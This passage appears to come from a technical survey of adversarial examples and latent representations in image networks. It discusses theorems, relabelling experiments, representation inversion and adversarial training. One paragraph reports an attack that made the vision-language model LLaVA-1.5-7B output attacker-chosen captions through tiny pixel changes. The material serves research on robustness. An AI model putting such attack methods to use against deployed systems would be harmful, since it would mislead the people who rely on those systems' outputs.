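A different theorem ignores the inside of the classifier and starts from the data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that every image is x = g(z), where z is a random Gaussian code with d coordinates and g is a smooth generator with Lipschitz constant L. They proved that if no category contains more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes after a change of length η or less is at least

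1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(η/L)²/2).

With η = 2L, this share is about 83%.

The reason is easiest to see with two equally common categories, where any classifier divides the latent space into two regions. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result in geometry, implies that the fewest codes lie near the boundary when it is a flat surface through the origin. Even then, about 95% of codes are within a distance of 2 of the boundary, because that distance is the size of a single coordinate. The whole code is much longer (about 22.6 in the earlier example with 512 dimensions), so almost every code is a relatively short step from the other category. A smooth generator turns that step into a limited change in the image.

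The theorem applies to every classifier, including a human viewer. It covers any change of label, even a correct one, such as when a step in the latent space turns a 3 into an 8. Fawzi and colleagues therefore concluded that if small changes don't fool people, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with a very large number of latent dimensions.

They compared the limit with real classifiers, using images from a generative adversarial network with 100 latent dimensions. The table shows how large a change, relative to the typical length of an image, is enough to flip the label of a quarter of the images. The third column comes from the theorem and the last two from attacks.

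| Classifier | Images | Limit for any classifier | Changes that stay among the generator's images | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | street numbers | 36% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| ResNet-101 | street numbers | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Wide ResNet | small photographs | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | small photographs | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The standard Wide ResNet fails after a change 500 times smaller than the theorem's upper bound. The theorem shows that perfect stability may be impossible, but it explains little of these networks' actual instability. Part of the gap may exist because the bound is loose for distances between images, as Fawzi and colleagues believe. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) adds that arguments of this kind explain why adversarial examples are so common but not why a single gradient step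 can find them.

Learning to model images doesn't guarantee protection either. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a generative model that also classified digits. The model misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of altered ones.

### On and off the data manifold

The smallest change that fooled the standard Wide ResNet was about 30 times smaller when the changed image did not have to be one the generator could produce. This fits the off-manifold account of adversarial examples. Training images constrain a network's output on the data manifold, but they constrain it little in the many directions that lead away from the manifold. An attacker can push the input in one of those directions.

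The account is hard to test on photographs because nobody can say exactly where their manifold ends, and a different lens or file compression also leaves faint marks on a picture. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided the problem by making their own data. Each image is a 60 by 60 pixel drawing of a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A formula turns a random code into 100 points on a curve and then into a picture, and a geometry program computes the true label from the points. This let Kindermans and Staats attack either the pixels or the code, and recompute the correct label whenever they changed the code.

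Kindermans and Staats trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-34, on 66 million drawings, without repeating any, to an accuracy of 98.75%. An attack on the pixels with a total length of 0.15 cut accuracy to 12.86%. The change averages 0.0025 per pixel, less than half the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed for AlexNet. Attacks on the code, which always produce another genuine drawing, had little effect, and the most effective of the nine sizes they tried still left accuracy at 94.8%.

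Attacks on the code and attacks on the pixels also caused different kinds of mistakes. The researchers judged how hard a drawing was by estimating how far its code had to move before the true label changed. About 53% of the drawings that the network misread without any attack were very close to the point where the true label changes, compared with 6% of all drawings. Errors from attacks on the code also tended to be close to that point, and many of those drawings look ambiguous to a person. Attacks on the pixels worked on almost any drawing, including ones with an obvious crossing.

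This result can be reconciled with the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, which predicts successful changes within the generator's own images. The theorem covers every change of label, while Kindermans and Staats counted only wrong answers. Their larger attacks on the code moved many drawings across the true boundary, where the network should change its answer.

Kindermans and Staats also trained a network on drawings with Gaussian noise added to the pixels, which widens the manifold to include slightly altered pictures. Accuracy under the pixel attack of length 0.15 rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried training with noise and found almost no benefit, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under attack. The scale of the noise may explain much of the difference. Kindermans and Staats used noise with a typical length of 4.8, 32 times the length of their attack, while Goodfellow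 and colleagues used noise no larger than their own attack. Only a small part of a random change lies in the worst direction, so the noise must be much larger than the attack to prepare a network for it.

The off-manifold account is persuasive for these drawings, but it isn't conclusive for photographs. At 120 by 120 pixels, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52% under an attack with the same average change per pixel. Kindermans and Staats note that training with noise had also helped much less in earlier tests on photographs. Even for the drawings, an attack still did more harm than random noise of equal length after training had made both kinds of input equally familiar, so being off the manifold can't be the whole explanation. Rival explanations are that the data contain predictive patterns people cannot see, or that networks pack too many features into too few dimensions.

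### How far the representation moves

A label can flip even when the representation has moved only a little, because the image may start close to the boundary between two categories. The high confidence of many wrong answers suggests larger movements, since the scores must change a great deal. For example, AlexNet's last layer can stretch distances by a factor of at most 4, so an attack that moves the list of scores by 20 must move the representation just before that layer by at least 5. Whether 5 is far depends on the distances between the representations of ordinary images.

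In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures by passing the output of an image network called CLIP to a language model. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The average score for image captions, which measures agreement with captions written by people, fell from 100.34 to 1.09. Average accuracy on questions about images fell from 54.55% to zero. In a separate test, the attacker chose a caption in advance and made the model produce it in nearly every case.

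In the standard model, the features of an original image and its altered version had a cosine similarity of only 0.53, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. When Malik and colleagues built the model around a robust image network and trained the rest of it adversarially, the similarity was about 0.95. Small changes to an image can therefore substantially change the standard model's internal features as well as its output, and the size of this effect depends on how the network was trained. LLaVA-1.5-7B is a small open model, so the figures may differ for the largest commercial systems.

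Adding random noise to the altered images raised the similarity from 0.53 to 0.71 and restored much of the model's performance. The features of altered images also shifted more under noise than those of ordinary images. Malik and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack pushes representations into a fragile region away from those of natural images. If so, the altered photograph's representation has moved away from its original neighbours but is not necessarily close to those of other natural images.

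A flipped label is therefore not in itself evidence against shared meaning. An altered photograph that AlexNet labels an ostrich may have a representation far from that of any real ostrich, because a category covers a large region and much of it may contain no natural images. A flipped label also does not show that the representation has lost information about the image. For example, the pair (x₁, 50·x₂) in the earlier table fails input stability but satisfies stable invertibility.

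## Classifiers trained on mislabelled adversarial images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the invisible changes that fool a classifier often contain real evidence for the wrong answer. They propose that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct category, and that networks learn these patterns because doing so improves accuracy. If so, an altered photograph of a bird that a network labels a cat would contain patterns typical of cats but too faint for people to see.

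### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y·f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over the data. This means that f tends to be higher for one category than for the other. A feature is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst small change δ to each input:

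E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A feature that passes the first test but fails the second is useful and non-robust.

The earlier linear example, x₁ + 50·x₂, shows why a network would learn such a feature. People can see only x₁. Suppose x₁ averages +1 in one category and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. Suppose x₂ averages +0.02 and −0.02 in the same two categories, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and varies independently of x₁ within each. After scaling, each number has a usefulness of 0.71, and either one alone gives 84% accuracy. The sum x₁ + 50·x₂ gives 92%, the best possible.

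If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.04, the usefulness of x₁ falls only to 0.68, but that of x₂ falls to −0.71, so x₂ now indicates the wrong category. The accuracy of a classifier that uses the sum drops to 49%, while one that uses only x₁ still gets 83% right. Standard training therefore favours the sum, while adversarial training favours x₁, even though x₁ alone is somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs.

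### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain features like x₂. They first trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then altered each training photograph until this network assigned it to a chosen target category. The total length of each change was at most 0.5, or just over two of the 255 brightness steps per value on average. They labelled each altered photograph with its target category and trained a new network on these images alone. Finally, they tested the new network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

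They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, every category was equally likely to be the target, so the visible content of a photograph did not predict its new label. In the fixed version, each category took the label of the next one on the list, so birds were labelled "cat" and deer were labelled "dog". A network that learned from the visible content of these images would call real birds cats and get almost every test photograph wrong.

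The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test photographs. It includes results from a second experiment, which used nine groups of categories from ImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

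The network trained with fixed targets classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. It gave only 16.2% of them the label that had been assigned to images with the same visible content in training.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with a robust network, one whose predictions rarely change when an image is altered slightly. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. The network trained with fixed targets now gave 65.5% of the test photographs the shifted label, as expected if it had learned from visible content.

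The random version is weaker evidence than the fixed one. A small change can slightly strengthen a visible feature of the target category, and a network can learn from this when visible features otherwise don't predict the label, as with random targets. Goh (2019) measured the effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using only ten features that he could prove were robust. A linear classifier trained on these features reached 23.5% accuracy with the random targets but only 6.81% with the fixed ones. This leakage therefore explains part of the 63.3% but does not seem to explain the 43.7%.

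Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, pointed out that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training photographs that it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these photographs and their wrong labels reached 49.7% on the test set. He also had a classifier of handwritten digits label pictures of clothing. A new network trained on those pictures and labels classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace sees all these experiments as distillation, in which the labels pass on what the first network has learned.

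Ilyas's team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that distilling features is what they had in mind, and that it works only if the first network's features also hold for real photographs. But Wallace's first network may have relied on visible features, such as a green background that made it label a horse a frog. His results therefore show that learning from wrong labels is not enough to establish that the network used invisible patterns. The evidence for such patterns comes from the fixed targets, where the visible content pointed to the wrong category, and from the control with a robust network.

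### Removing the non-robust features

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to strip the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They altered a random training photograph until its representation in a robust network matched that of another photograph, then gave it the other photograph's label. The robust network makes little use of non-robust features, so the matching should not copy them. For comparison, they built a second set the same way with a standard network. The images in this second set still looked mostly like the random starting photographs, so their labels appeared wrong.

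They then trained new networks and attacked them with changes of a total length of up to 0.25 or 0.5.

| Training | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, set made with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, set made with the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

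Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network considerably more robust. This suggests that the vulnerability depends partly on the data, not only on the network's design or training method.

The effect is much smaller under other attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the stripped set. A network trained on it was 12.37% accurate under a stronger attack that could change each value by up to 4/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) allowed changes of up to 8/255 and measured 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that sets of this kind still contain non-robust features, which would explain much of the gap.

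### Coherent by a different measure of distance

The test photographs in the relabelling experiment are unaltered, so whatever helps the second network classify them must also occur in natural photographs. With fixed targets, the visible content of the training images was misleading, so what the network learned came from the small changes. At least some of those changes must therefore contain patterns that are correlated with the target category in natural photographs.

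A latent space may then be coherent with respect to patterns that people do not use. If altering an image of a bird moves its representation towards those of cats, the network may be responding to a pattern that does help to tell cats from birds. The space still lacks input stability, because the change to the image is tiny, and it still lacks shared meaning, because that depends on what people see.

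Ilyas and colleagues make the idea precise for two categories whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, a table of how the inputs vary. The natural distance for this task is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives a change v the length

√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

When the inputs vary independently, as in the linear example, this means measuring each change in standard deviations. A change of 0.04 in x₂ is two standard deviations, so it counts as much as a change of 2 in x₁. The attack is small in ordinary distance but large in the distance that matters for the task. Ilyas and colleagues prove, in a simplified version of the problem, that an attack does the least harm for a given total variance when the variance is equal in every direction. The two distances are then proportional. Adversarial training moves the learned covariance towards this case, which makes the classifier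 less sensitive in directions like x₂.

The experiment measured the labels that networks gave, not the distances between representations, so it does not prove that real latent spaces work this way. The accuracy also reflects what a network learned from tens of thousands of changes together, so many individual changes could contain no useful pattern.

### Adversarial examples that are not features

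Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed how to make changes that seem to contain no such pattern. He attacked one network, f, while using ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same task from different random starting weights. For an image with true label y and target t, he searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y),

where L is a network's loss for a given label. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. A pattern that really predicts the target category should affect all the networks, so the search avoids it.

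With changes of up to 8/255 per value, the method made f give the target label 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network did so only 0.8% of the time. With the usual method, these rates were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on his altered images gave 2.5% of the test photographs their true label and 75.9% the shifted one, so it had learned from the visible content and had learned nothing useful from the changes.

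For comparison, he also trained networks on images made with the usual method. They gave the true label to 23.7% of the test photographs and the shifted label to 40.4%, so they relied more on visible content than on hidden patterns. When he limited the total length of the change instead, the networks relied slightly more on hidden patterns, giving the true label to 33.2% and the shifted label to 27.3%. The preference for non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues observed therefore depends on the kind and size of the attack.

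Nakkiran also built a task in which, he argues, the data have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training images, including those with wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

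He also objects that the formal definition is empty, because for any robust feature there is another function that agrees with it on all natural data but flips after a tiny step away from the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept a similar point, that their definition would count a visible feature plus a useless, fragile term as non-robust. They answer that an attack on such a feature would flip only the useless term, so the second network would have linked the visible part to the wrong category and failed on the test photographs, which did not happen.

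In their reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues agree that some adversarial examples are bugs and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still learn useful but fragile patterns. They also note that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other networks and that networks learn nothing useful from them, which fits their explanation of transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had compared five network designs and found that the better a design learned from the relabelled images, the more often the first network's adversarial examples fooled it.

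Crawford and colleagues also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured altered photographs at random, as they had the training images, and found that the two kinds responded differently. About 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label. Of those made to fool only one network, about 86% went back to their true label. Very small attacks often produced bugs, while larger ones mostly used non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuous spectrum, so a single adversarial example may be partly a bug and partly a feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that adversarial examples come from superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions.

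### Other training tasks and other images

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful beyond classification. They trained networks on three tasks that need no labels: matching different versions of the same image, filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary images. Across these tasks and ordinary classification, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for the dataset made with a robust network and 0.307 for the dataset made with a standard one. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

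These patterns do predict the categories of natural photographs, so calling them "not real" is too strong. Training without labels does little to make a network represent a faint pattern when the image also contains a large, visible object. But the finding is evidence against the idea that all networks share one hidden measure of similarity. When Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a network trained to match versions of an image, another network trained on the same task reached 60% accuracy with them, while an ordinary classifier reached 19%.

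The relabelling result also holds for medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of small medical images, and accuracy was well above chance on all of them. On tissue images, for example, it was 59%, where guessing would give 11%. They used only random targets, so faint visible features may account for part of this accuracy, as Goh found for CIFAR-10.

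Non-robust features can also cause errors when nobody is attacking the network. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks. Mouton and colleagues found that a standard network classified ordinary tissue images more accurately than a robust one, by 88.55% to 76.08%. On images with blurring, added noise and other common kinds of damage, the robust network was more accurate, by 45.78% to 24.89%. The same reversal occurred on most of the other datasets, so non-robust features seem to be reliable mainly for images that closely resemble the training data.

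## Unlike images with nearly the same representation

A flipped label is only weak evidence against shared meaning. A more direct test is to look for two images that look nothing alike to people but have almost the same representation. Representation inversion is a way to search for them. Given a starting image x and a target image t, the search adjusts a change δ to minimise

‖R(x + δ) − R(t)‖₂.

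The search uses the target's representation but not its pixels. If any two inputs with nearly the same representation share a meaning, then any image that solves this problem well should look like t, whatever x looked like.

### Inversion with a prior

Early work on inverting deep classifiers aimed to show what information each layer keeps. It added a prior, which is a built-in preference for natural-looking pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and minimised

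‖R(x) − R(t)‖² / ‖R(t)‖² + penalties on x.

One penalty discourages extreme pixel values. The other grows with the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patches over speckle. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each of the 20 stages of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 photographs. The distance between the representations of a photograph and its reconstruction was rarely more than 20% of the average distance between the representations of two photographs. At the last stage, which has only 1,000 numbers, it was 8.5%.

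The early layers produced near-copies of the photograph, which grew fuzzier with depth. The last layers produced images composed of similar parts. A photograph of a flamingo, for example, led to several flamingos or pieces of flamingo in different places and sizes. These pictures differ from the original, but a person would still recognise the subject.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet, using natural photographs and their representations. Each decoder learned to minimise the average squared error in the pixels. The best possible decoder for this goal returns

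f(r) = E[image | R(image) = r],

the average of all natural images whose representation is r. The average is sharp where those images agree and blurry where they differ. If half of them showed a red apple and half a green one, the decoder would draw an apple of a colour in between. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) blames this averaging for the over-smoothed look of the results.

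The decoder recovered the colours and rough positions of large objects even from the 1,000 category scores in AlexNet's last layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from the higher layers were sharper but had lost both the colours and the positions. A detail missing from one reconstruction may therefore still be present in the representation.

### Inversion without a prior

Mahendran and Vedaldi also tried a much weaker smoothness penalty. The representations still matched very accurately, but the pictures barely resembled natural images. At the last stage, making the penalty one hundred times weaker reduced the remaining distance between the representations from 8.5% to 5.3%.

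Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, searched for images that two more recent networks, both transformers, would classify as a chosen handwritten digit. The images they found looked like random noise, but the networks gave the chosen digit a probability of at least 0.9. This is weaker evidence about latent spaces, because the search only had to match ten output probabilities, not a hidden representation. The search also began with random images, which helps explain why the results look random.

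Engstrom and colleagues started from a photograph instead of noise. They minimised its distance from the target at the next-to-last layer of a standard ResNet-50, with no prior and no limit on δ. The resulting images had nearly the same representations as their targets but tended to look almost identical to the starting photographs. As in the linear example, the change was barely visible even though nothing in the search required it to be small. On a robust network, the same procedure produced images that resembled their targets.

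### Giving one photograph the representation of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had already measured this effect on a large scale. They took a source image and an unrelated "guide" image and searched for an image I that minimises

‖Rₖ(I) − Rₖ(guide)‖²,

where Rₖ is the representation at layer k. No pixel value of I could differ from the source by more than a fixed limit, usually 10 of the 255 brightness steps. At this limit the altered images looked like their sources, and people could not see the guide in them.

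Sabour and colleagues tested more than 20,000 pairs on Caffenet, a near-copy of AlexNet, at a layer of 4,096 numbers just before the category scores. On average, the distance to the guide's representation fell to 32% of its original value with a limit of 5 steps, 12% with a limit of 10, and 5% with a limit of 25.

The team compared the altered images with ordinary photographs to judge whether they were close to their guides. An altered image was usually much closer to its guide than photographs in the guide's category were to their own nearest neighbours. In 71% of 100 sampled pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. The figure was 87% in GoogLeNet, another image classifier. Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's.

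The altered images' representations were also typical of photographs near the guide. Sabour and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the representations of those photographs, and an altered image's representation fitted it about as well as those of other nearby photographs did. Adversarial examples made only to change the label did not fit as well, so matching a representation produces a different kind of adversarial example.

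With low-resolution images and handwritten characters, the researchers often had to allow larger changes, which left visible traces of the guide. The method also often failed at the 4,096-number layer of a network retrained to recognise photographic styles. The near-collisions were mostly specific to one network. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but they usually didn't choose the guide's label.

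### Why unlike images can match

Caffenet turns an image of 154,587 numbers into a representation of 4,096 numbers. A typical image therefore has at least 150,491 independent directions in which a tiny step barely changes the representation. A network that compresses images this much must give many of them nearly the same representation. But the compression doesn't explain why those images look different. If the network discarded only details that people can't see, images with nearly the same representation would all look alike.

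An image's representation can be made to partly match the guide's even at a layer that doesn't compress the image. Caffenet's second convolutional layer has 186,624 numbers, more than the image itself. Sabour and colleagues reduced the distance to the guide at this layer to 66% of its original value with a limit of 10 steps, and to 45% with a limit of 25. The match is much looser than at the later layer, but small changes to the image still move the representation a long way.

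Near-collisions do not require training either. Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on copies of Caffenet with random weights. At the 4,096-number layer and a limit of 10 steps, one kind of random weights gave the same average as the trained network, 12%, and the usual random starting weights gave 26%. The network's structure may therefore be enough to allow near-collisions, which is consistent with the proofs about random networks described earlier.

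They also tested whether near-linearity could explain the effect. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image and used that to calculate the change. The resulting images kept at least 80% of the original distance to the guide. The linear approximation therefore works poorly for finding these changes, even though it is often enough to find one that flips a label.

### Natural images and arbitrary images

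These pairs disprove the claim that any two inputs with nearly the same representation share a meaning, and they are easy to make for the networks in these experiments. But at least one image in each pair was produced by optimisation, so the claim may still hold for natural photographs.

Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders offer some evidence that photographs with similar category scores tend to look alike. From those scores, a decoder can place a large object roughly where it belongs. If photographs with similar scores had unrelated colours and layouts, their average would be a grey blur, and the decoder could not do this. Mahendran and Vedaldi also argue that the finely structured noise used in such attacks is very unlikely to occur in natural images. But a few dissimilar photographs with matching representations would barely change an average, so this evidence supports only a claim about typical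 photographs.

The restriction to natural images is also hard to apply in practice, because it may not be possible to tell from a representation whether an image is natural or altered. The representations of altered images fit in among those of natural ones. A search engine that compares holiday photographs by their representations may work well, but it could return the wrong pictures if someone uploads an image whose representation was made to match that of a different image.

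### How much of the picture comes from the network

A recognisable reconstruction does not prove that the original input looked like it. Sabour and colleagues applied Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion method to their altered images, which looked like the source images. Reconstructions from the lower layers also resembled the source, but those from the higher layers resembled the guide. Many images match a given higher-layer representation, and the method's prior selects one that looks natural.

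A trained decoder can add even more. Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted older, hand-designed image descriptions computed from black-and-white copies of photographs. Their decoders often gave sky, sea, grass and trees the right colours. The descriptions contained no colour, so the decoders must have added it based on the picture's content and their training. The same could happen when a decoder inverts AlexNet, but there it is harder to tell what the decoder added from what the representation contains.

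One way to reduce this problem is to use a prior with no knowledge of particular objects. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, did this with CLIP, which turns both images and texts into lists of 512 numbers so that a picture and its caption have similar lists. CLIP has no generator. Fort and Whitaker wrote the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions,

I = ½ + ½·tanh(P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄),

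where Pᵣ is a picture of r by r pixels, enlarged to 224 by 224 before the addition. The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the layers at once to raise the cosine similarity between CLIP's representation of I and the target's.

The sum changes which solution the search finds. The single pixel of P₁ affects all 50,176 pixels of the final image, so its gradient is all of their gradients added together. If brightening each pixel would improve the match, the gradients reinforce each other and P₁ changes quickly. If half the pixels should get brighter and half darker, as in fine speckle, the gradients cancel and only the high-resolution layers respond. The search therefore tends to build up broad shapes before fine patterns.

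At each step, Fort and Whitaker also averaged over three CLIP models and over 32 copies of the image, each shifted by up to 56 pixels and with random noise added. An image that matches only when every pixel is in exactly the right place then scores badly. After 100 steps, the search produced coherent pictures of subjects such as Cambridge on a winter night and a volcanic eruption in Iceland.

Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the method. Optimising the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, noise and extra models gave some structure but no coherent image. Adding the layers at many resolutions gave a natural-looking picture. The strength of high and low frequencies in the generated images also followed the pattern typical of photographs. They attribute this to the prior, so it is not evidence about CLIP.

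Fort and Whitaker also reconstructed photographs from CLIP's representations, which are about 300 times smaller than the images. The reconstructions kept the main objects, colours and layout, but details varied between runs. The evidence for their quality is a set of example pictures. Fort and Whitaker report that quality varied between runs and prompts, and that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. They often added the prompt "Optical Character Recognition" with a negative weight, because otherwise the content of the main prompt tended to appear in the picture as text.

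Fort and Whitaker conclude that networks such as CLIP contain rich knowledge of how to generate images. The pictures partly support this. The sum of layers is the same for every prompt and includes no information about volcanoes or Cambridge, so the content must come from CLIP. The smooth, natural look depends heavily on the prior. But images with nearly the same representation still need not share a meaning. The highest-resolution layer can produce any image by itself, so the noise-like matches are still possible solutions, even though the search reaches a different one. Fort and Whitaker describe the images that match a representation as a mixture of recognisable pictures and noise-like patterns.

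### Recovering images from noisy representations

Inversion can also test how precise a representation must be to recover the image from it. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added Gaussian noise to representations of 64 photographs, then searched for the image that best matched each noisy version. They measured the noise by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and noisy activations. At a distance of 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the activations.

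Their "representation size" is the largest correlation distance at which the recovered image is still within 0.1 of the original, measured by the correlation distance between their pixels. The table gives the average representation size for VGG19, an image classifier. The second column gives the number of activations for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Where the noise was added | Numbers per image | Representation size |
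|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with no classifier | 150,528 | 0.32 |
| Convolutional layer 1 | 3,211,264 | 0.81 |
| Layer 3 | 1,605,632 | 0.78 |
| Layer 5 | 802,816 | 0.73 |
| Layer 9 | 401,408 | 0.40 |
| Layer 13 | 100,352 | 0.11 |

The first row shows how much the prior contributes. Onoo and colleagues used the Deep Image Prior, an untrained image-generating network whose structure produces smooth pictures more easily than speckle. The search adjusts this network's weights instead of the pixels. The prior alone could remove noise up to a distance of 0.32, so it cannot explain the much higher values in layers 1 to 5. At layer 9, the average is only slightly higher than the prior's, and the values vary widely between images. At layer 13, the average is lower than the prior's.

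Redundancy explains much of the tolerance to noise. Layer 1 has about 21 times as many numbers as the image, so most combinations of activations do not correspond to any image. Near a given photograph, changes to the pixels can move the representation in at most 150,528 of its 3.2 million dimensions, which contain less than 5% of the variance of random noise. The rest of the noise has little effect on which image matches best, because no small change to the image can reproduce it. Onoo and colleagues illustrate this with 100 simulated neurons that all respond to a single number, which can still be recovered after noise disturbs their responses.

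The early layers of VGG19 are therefore close to stably invertible when the errors are random. This is consistent with the near-collisions, which were found by searching for the worst case and are closest in late layers. The same group found a similar tolerance in the lower layers of two language models, BERT and OPT-350m, but not in GPT-2.

Onoo and colleagues propose that a representation represents whatever can be recovered from it, even if that differs from the input. By this definition, the representation of one of Sabour's altered images could represent the guide, which they would call a misrepresentation. What a representation represents then depends on the recovery method, including its prior. For example, they found that images of pure noise had a representation size of zero at every layer of VGG19. They suggest that representation size reflects how well the network has learned to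 handle an image, but the Deep Image Prior is also poorly suited to reproducing noise, which may explain part of the result.

A failed reconstruction can mislead in the same way. When Onoo and colleagues inverted a large CLIP model with the Deep Image Prior, they often got a single flat colour. Fort and Whitaker recovered recognisable scenes from the final 512 numbers of smaller CLIP models, so a blank result may be due to the recovery method rather than a lack of information in the representation.

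## The representations of adversarially trained networks

Surprisingly, a robust network can be inverted without a prior, even though adversarial training only requires a classifier to keep its prediction when an image changes slightly. The training has no explicit requirement for images that look completely different.

### The min-max objective

Written as a formula, the adversarial training described earlier looks for the weights θ that solve

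min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here L is the loss on an image x with label y, and the inner problem is to find the change δ of length at most ε that increases the loss the most.

Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This starts from a random change and repeats

δ ← P(δ + a·g/‖g‖₂),

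where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and a is the step length. The steps go uphill, because the goal is a higher loss. The projection P shrinks δ back to length ε whenever it gets longer than that.

Engstrom and colleagues used seven steps of length 0.5 and an ε of 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 3, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, shifts each pixel value by about two of the 255 brightness steps. Each weight update needs seven extra gradient computations, so training takes about eight times as much computation.

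They trained the 50-layer network ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's categories into nine groups: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. The table gives the accuracy on test photographs.

| Training | Photographs | No attack | Attack of length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Restricted ImageNet | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Adversarial | Restricted ImageNet | 92.39% | 81.91% |
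| Standard | ImageNet | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Adversarial | ImageNet | 57.90% | 35.16% |

These attacks took 20 steps, and increasing the number to 100 made little difference.

Engstrom and colleagues regard adversarial training as a prior on the features a network learns. The earlier inversion experiments used priors during the search, so those priors could add content to the picture. Adversarial training applies its prior while the network learns, and the search needs none. People ignore changes as small as those used in adversarial training, so training a network to ignore them too makes it less likely to use features that people cannot see. Engstrom and colleagues compare this prior to convolutional layers, which designers introduced to make networks less sensitive to an object's position.

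### Inverting a robust representation

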